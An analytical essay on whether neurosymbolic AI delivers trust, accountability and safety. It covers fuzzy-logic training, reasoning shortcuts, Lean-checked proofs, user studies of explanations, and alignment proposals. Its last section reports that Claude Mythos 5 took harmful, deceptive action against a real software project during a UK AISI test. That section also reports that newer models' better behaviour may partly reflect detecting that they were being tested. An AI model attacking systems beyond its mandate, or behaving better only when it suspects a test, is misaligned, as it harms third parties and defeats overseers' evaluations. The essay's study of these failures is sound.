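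Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, compared many such functions. The one above, the Reichenbach implication, was among the best. Many others, including some of the best known, worked badly in training, often because the score stayed flat over a wide range of inputs and so gave no direction for improvement.

They tested the functions on handwritten digits, with labels for only 1% of the images and rules such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit". The Reichenbach implication, with matching functions for "and" and "all", raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.5%. Only about 8% of the correction raised the "then" part of the rules, while the rest lowered the "if" part, the equivalent of no longer detecting the stop sign.

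Reducing the network's confidence in the "if" part was nearly always correct, because two random images both show a zero only about once in a hundred times. Similarly, most pictures of roads don't contain a stop sign, so a network could become more accurate on average while missing more of the signs, which are the only cases where the rule matters.

An obvious fix is a function that only ever raises b. Van Krieken and colleagues tried one, the Gödel implication, and in one comparison accuracy fell to 90.5%, well below the network's accuracy without rules. Their best result, 98.0%, came from a mixture of functions that does not obey the usual laws of logic. This is awkward for Lamb's argument, which values logic for its precise meaning. A purely neural method of the time did better, reaching 98.9% with just 100 labelled images.

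### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A separate reasoning program applies its rules exactly, so training can't weaken them. But a system that uses one can still suffer from reasoning shortcuts, where a model satisfies its rules and gets the right answers while its concepts mean something unintended. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses these shortcuts.

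The main example is a car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. A network turns each camera image into concepts such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and a logic program uses these to decide whether to stop or go. The training data records only whether the car should stop, because labelling every concept is expensive.

With these two concepts, there are four situations: an empty road, a red light, a pedestrian, or both. For the empty road, the network must output neither concept. For each of the other three, it can output "red light", "pedestrian" or both, and the program correctly stops the car. So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of assigning the concepts give perfect decisions, and only one of them is intended. More training images of the same kind don't help, because all 27 give the same decision on every image.

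The mistake becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the network. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting it in an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. If the network labels pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on when there are people in the road, even though its decision satisfies every rule in its logic program.

The explanations are also wrong, even in the original car. When it stops for a pedestrian, the proof trace gives a red light as the reason. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb count such traces as an advantage of rules, but a trace is useful only if its symbols mean what they appear to mean. This problem arises whenever a network has to produce the symbols from images or other raw data. It did not arise in the loan example because the inputs were recorded facts.

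Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2025 overview (updated in August 2026) that a hybrid system with reasoning shortcuts can still make decisions as accurate as those of a model with the right concepts, provided the task stays the same. They also say it is hard to know how often shortcuts occur in real applications, although researchers have found them in many benchmark tests.

### What the remedies cost

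Better training data sometimes solves the problem. The overview uses a task in which a network sees pictures of two digits and learns only from their sum. If the training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, there are ten ways to read the first pair and six ways to read the second, so 60 readings fit the data and only one is correct. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out the other 59. The first new example determines the 5, which then determines the 4 and the 3, and the 3 determines the 2.

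No such examples exist for the car, because its rule treats red lights and pedestrians the same way. Engineers then need other remedies, and each has a drawback.

| Remedy | Cost or limit |
|---|---|
| Label the concepts in the training images | Expensive; 20 yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, and the network can still go wrong on those without labels |
| Provide a few labelled examples of each concept | Cheaper, but works only if the network's internal representation groups images of the same concept together |
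| Add rules that distinguish the concepts | Needs an expert, and some tasks have no suitable rule to add |
| Train on several tasks that share the concepts | Needs correct answers for every task |
| Make the network reconstruct the image from its concepts | Needs an extra network, and prevents concepts from merging but not from swapping |

The overview recommends training on both the sum and the product of the digits. In the example with two training pairs, this still leaves four readings, because swapping the 4 with the 5, or the 3 with the 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. The overview mistakenly says that this training removes every shortcut, so shortcuts are evidently easy to miss, even for specialists.

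In their overview, Marconato and colleagues list ten remedies for the shortcuts. Researchers had tested four of these on real dashcam images, and none eliminated the shortcuts. The four included labelling the concepts, which had worked on arithmetic and simpler images. Marconato and colleagues conclude that finding an effective remedy that doesn't require extensive labelling is still an open problem.

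### Proofs that a computer can check

A separate checker gives the strongest guarantee when it doesn't need the network to interpret anything. Mathematics is the clearest example. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and its checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which The New York Times covered in "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science" (2026). The hypothesis held that, in the worst case, the time to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of short conditions. In "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that the refutation came with a proof checked in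 Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm for it without human input.

In OpenAI's case, a neural model found the proof and a symbolic program checked it, so nobody had to explain the model. The theorem would be just as certain even if the model had failed many times first or reached the idea in a way no one understands. Mathematicians have to trust only that the checker works and that the formal statement correctly expresses the refutation, and they can inspect both.

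The refutation supports Lamb's recent emphasis on provable guarantees. It also weakens an older premise of the argument he made with d'Avila Garcez, that trusting a system usually requires a description of it. The proof shows why the theorem is true but not why the model wrote it.

Checking a Lean proof is much easier than checking a rule extracted from a network, because the proof contains every step and the checker only has to verify them.

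This method works poorly for tasks without a formal definition of success. Mathematicians can define every term in a theorem about 3-SAT. An engineer can define braking and write down the stop-sign rule, but nobody has a formula for which camera images contain a stop sign. The sign may be faded, half hidden by a tree or printed on an advertisement. A network has to judge whether a sign is there, and the checker can only work with the network's answer. For a task such as summarising a patient's records fairly, it isn't even clear what rule a program should check.

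Many tasks fall between these extremes. A program can check whether a schedule double-books a room or a plan breaks a stated limit. Albinhassan's symbolic checker improved small language models this way. Such programs can't check requirements that nobody has written down. Timing also matters, because a faulty proof does no harm while it waits to be checked, but a moving car needs a safe alternative as soon as the shield rejects an action.

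### Testing the system as a whole

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what it is supposed to do. Renkhoff and colleagues surveyed both for neurosymbolic AI and could find no earlier survey of the subject. They concluded that existing methods can partly test the neural and symbolic parts separately, but that some designs require modified methods or new ones. They see a need for testing frameworks made for neurosymbolic systems, but are optimistic about using the symbolic part to check the network's predictions.

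Reasoning shortcuts show why testing the parts separately isn't enough. The car's logic program would pass its test because the rules are correct, and the car's decisions would pass because they are accurate. The fault is in the meaning of the concepts that the network sends to the program. Testers can find the fault directly by comparing those concepts with labelled images, but the labels are often missing.

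A formal proof can have the same weakness. Engineers can translate a network into a logical formula and try to prove that the car always stops for pedestrians. The proof requires a definition of "pedestrian", which in neurosymbolic verification comes from a trained network. If that network has learned a shortcut, the proof may be valid without showing that the car stops for actual pedestrians.

Researchers have made some progress since the survey. Marconato and colleagues describe countrss, a 2024 tool that estimates, before anyone trains a model, how many shortcuts a task allows. They also report that Takemura and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure to check whether a set of rules permits only the intended concepts. Engineers could use either method to discover, before they build the car, that the rule about red lights and pedestrians is ambiguous.

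For models that are already trained, the overview suggests training several networks on the same task and comparing their concepts. If the concepts differ, at least one network has learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

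## Does the argument reach accountability and alignment?

Lamb argues from explanation to trust and accountability. The argument links four conditions that do not always occur together: an explanation exists, people understand it, they can correct the system or answer for it, and the system does what they intend.

In the loan example, the bank has the exact rule "(A or C) and not B", so an explanation exists. A loan officer may read it without knowing that C, the favoured postcode, is a proxy for ethnicity. An officer who does know may have no authority to overrule the system. And if the bank removes the postcode, the retrained unit may still not lend as the bank wants, because nobody has decided how much profit to give up for fairness. Logic helps most with the explanation, while solving the other problems depends largely on people and institutions.

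### People who see only what the machine selects

Many organisations use an AI system for advice and leave the final decision to a person, who is then accountable for it. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb argue that this person often has little real control. The system handles far more data than an expert could check in time, so experts gradually feel less able to overrule it. It also selects the data they see, so they decide on partial information unless they can extract knowledge from the system and question it.

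Suppose a hospital system reads 2,000 scans and passes 20 to a doctor. She can check those 20, but she won't see a tumour the system missed in the other 1,980. To find such mistakes, she needs to know how the system treats scans she hasn't seen, such as whether it ever rejects one with a certain kind of shadow. She can't learn this from an explanation of why it chose the 20, but she could from a complete set of rules extracted from the system.

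D'Avila Garcez and Lamb also want users to be able to accept an outcome but reject the reason for it. This is useful because a doctor who can only click "agree" or "disagree" cannot report that a correct diagnosis rests on a bad reason.

The argument depends on the assumption that explanations help people catch errors. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues tested this in *Show me the evidence* (2026) with 208 people recruited online. Each person saw eight factual claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave a level of certainty, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research, and all of them could open the two documents it was based on. One group got no further explanation, another read reasons for the verdict,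 and a third read reasons for the system's uncertainty.

| Group | Used wrong verdicts | Used correct verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35.5% | 72.8% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 39.5% | 76.1% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 32.1% | 71.4% | 55% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. People who read explanations found them more helpful than the control group found its bare restatement of the verdict, but they opened less of the evidence. This is awkward for Lamb's argument, because he complains that decision makers see too little of the data.

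The study doesn't refute d'Avila Garcez and Lamb. Its explanations were ordinary prose written by a language model, not rules from a sound extraction method, and they supported the verdict even when it was wrong. The participants were not experts, and choosing to do more research is not quite the same as spotting an error. Still, the result shows that adding a plausible explanation doesn't necessarily improve oversight.

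D'Avila Garcez and Lamb put more weight on questioning a system than on reading its explanations. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) ran a small preliminary experiment on this with 42 people, reported in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*. Participants predicted bicycle rentals with help from a transparent model, which the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data so that it made odd mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Half could question an AI assistant about the model, and the other half had a fixed list of questions and answers. The groups then answered 34% and 31% of questions about the model's mistakes correctly, which was not a significant difference; guessing would have scored 17%. Participants no longer had the assistant when they answered, so the test measured what they had learned. An official who can question a system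 while deciding might do better.

The form of help also seems to matter. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on questions where a model had low confidence, people who saw its two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), one kind of assistance raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right and did not significantly change it when the model was wrong. Designers of neurosymbolic systems would therefore have to test their explanations on the people who will use them, and few have done so.

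### Finding bias from the outside

Lamb himself helped expose bias in a system without looking inside it. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, tested Google Translate on languages such as Hungarian and Turkish, where one pronoun can mean "he" or "she". They took 1,019 occupations from US labour statistics, wrote sentences like "he/she is an engineer" in 12 of these languages, and counted the pronouns in Google's English translations.

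The translations used a male pronoun 58.9% of the time, a female one 11.8% and a neutral one 15.9%. The researchers could not identify a pronoun in the rest. For jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the male share was 71.6% and the female share 4.2%.

Because these figures might simply reflect who does the jobs, Prates and colleagues counted the system as biased only if its translations were more skewed towards men than employment was. Averaged over the occupations, women made up 35.9% of the workers, but only about 17% of the translations that used "he" or "she" used "she". The comparison is rough, because the employment figures are American and the languages are spoken mostly elsewhere.

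The paper appeared online in September 2018 and attracted press coverage. That December, Google began offering both a feminine and a masculine translation for some sentences. Johnson (2018), writing for Google in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, acknowledged that the company's models could reflect gender bias. Google cited no particular study, and Prates and colleagues write that they cannot know whether theirs had any effect.

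The researchers needed only access to the service and a standard to compare it with, so some accountability is possible without extracting rules or otherwise inspecting a model's internals. But outside tests find only the biases that someone thinks to look for. Rule extraction could in principle reveal others, if the rules were complete and the reader could understand their terms.

### What "safety" means in Lamb's work

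D'Avila Garcez and Lamb list safety with trust, interpretability and accountability in the abstract of their 2020 paper, but they never define safety. They mention that Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had voiced concerns about AI's impact on humanity, but do not discuss an AI system that escapes human control or deceives its developers. When they write about people losing control, they mean experts who depend on a machine's selection of data.

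Lamb's 2026 proposal for a verification stage outside the agent is more useful here, because a separate checker could block a forbidden action regardless of why the agent attempted it. But the proposal only covers checking actions against rules, and is far from a theory of how to give an AI system the right goals.

Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, involves two problems. The first is stating the right goal. A bank that rewards a model only for avoiding defaults may get a model that refuses every applicant. The second is getting the trained system to pursue that goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward correctly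 specified the goal, but the agent had learned to move to the right instead of seeking the coin.

Logic can help people state a goal explicitly, and a program can then check it for contradictions. Extraction can show them what the system has learned from their data, as when the bank discovers that its system uses postcodes, but neither method can determine what their goals should be.

Constraints can help get a system to pursue the goal. A hard constraint could stop the agent in the game from leaving a level without the coin, if the program can recognise the coin, but the agent's own aim would stay the same. Extracting rules from the agent might reveal that aim, but only if someone compared its behaviour on levels with the coin in different places. On the original levels, "go right" and "get the coin" predict the same moves, so both rules would have perfect fidelity.

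### Alignment through shared concepts

Wagner and Garcez (2024), in *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, propose logic as a common language in which people can question a network and correct it. They consider ordinary language too ambiguous for this. They also reject the standard alignment method, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours those they prefer. They argue that this method is ineffective and that it harms the workers who have to read the worst material.

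Their main example uses a network that classifies photographs. For each concept, such as "striped" or "horse-like", they collected 150 example images and 150 counterexamples, then trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the network's internal activity. This let them query the network with logical statements. The statement "everything horse-like and striped is a zebra" scored 0.98 out of 1 across 3,000 images.

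The network also classified a picture of a quagga, an extinct animal with a brown striped coat, as a zebra. Wagner and Garcez added the rule that a horse-like, striped animal that is not black and white is not a zebra. The rule scored 0.09 before further training and 0.94 after five rounds. The network's "zebra" score for the quagga fell to 0.08, while its "horse-like and striped" score stayed at 0.97. With soft constraints, a network can satisfy a rule like this by no longer detecting stripes, but the 0.97 score shows that this did not happen here.

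The example shows that people can change a network by stating a rule. It also shows that a rule can introduce an error. The network was right before the change, since zoologists classify the quagga as a subspecies of the plains zebra. The method helped the network follow the user's instruction but did not check whether the instruction was correct.

They report earlier experiments on predicting income, credit risk and reoffending, in which logical constraints improved measures of fairness without reducing accuracy. In the credit example, the constraint requires men and women in matching risk classes to have the same average predicted default rate. Here too, logic can express the definition of fairness precisely, but people have to decide whether it is the right one.

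Wagner and Garcez acknowledge that alignment has to cover matters such as privacy and autonomy as well as fairness and explanations. They leave large language models to future work. Their approach would be harder to apply to these models because someone has to choose the concepts and supply examples of each, which is manageable for a concept like "striped" but much harder for one like "misleading".

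*AI beyond ChatGPT* (Garcez, 2025) makes a broader case for accountability. Garcez argues that blaming the human who oversees an AI system solves nothing unless that person can interpret its answers, ask what would happen if something changed, and intervene. He also wants a wider "accountability ecosystem" that includes internal audits, external accreditation, investigative journalism and risk-based regulation. His case study is a neural network that predicts problem gambling. He and his colleagues extracted rules from it and tested for indirect gender bias. Garcez thanks Lamb for comments but is the article's sole author.

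This account of accountability is more complete than the 2020 paper's because it includes who would act on an explanation. It also makes accountability less dependent on neurosymbolic AI, since auditors and journalists can investigate any system they can test, as the Google Translate case showed.

### Proofs or judgment

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), from outside the neurosymbolic field, call for stronger guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose three components: a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

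Lamb's external rule base would check whether an action breaks a rule, while the world model is meant to predict what the action would cause. For example, an electricity company could have a rule against switching off a hospital's supply, but it would need a model of the grid to discover that switching off a distant power line has the same effect. The proof is only as reliable as the model. Engineers can describe a power grid in equations, but nobody has a comparable model of how people will react to advice. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple has directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, aims to develop checks based on world models for particular fields.

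OpenAI relies much more on judgment. Its public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI" (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The company sets some firm boundaries, but within them it wants models to infer what people value when their instructions don't cover a situation. It is also exploring ways to teach models the reasons behind the principles.

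A model that uses judgment can handle cases that no rule writer foresaw, whereas a verifier can check only what someone has specified. But OpenAI cannot prove that a model has learned the values in the document, so this approach relies on training and testing to get a system to pursue its goal. A verifier can enforce the few limits that people can define exactly, while the model uses judgment for everything else.

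### A test case from July 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took harmful and deceptive action against a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute reports in "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026) that no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident" (October 2026), the model had internet access during the test and its cybersecurity safeguards were off.

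The rule that applied is easy to write: do not act against anyone's system without the owner's consent. To enforce it, a checker would have to recognise who owns a system, whether the owner has consented, and whether an action is hostile. Hostility is especially difficult to recognise because strangers contribute code to public software projects every day, and a harmful contribution can look like a helpful one.

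A cruder rule would have avoided these concepts. The institute could have had a separate program block every network address not on a permitted list. That program would not have to identify ownership or harm, and it would work however the model reasons. This is the strongest support the case gives to Lamb's idea of a checker outside the agent. But the list would also prevent legitimate work on outside projects, and an agent that people use for such work needs the harder rule.

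Better concepts inside the model might not have prevented the attacks. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. It could apparently apply the relevant concept when asked and still act against it. A logical query about whether such an attack is harmful could also have returned a reassuring answer.

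Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also more often included the claim that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the model detecting a test. Rules extracted from those replays could accurately describe how the model behaves under test without covering how it behaves elsewhere.
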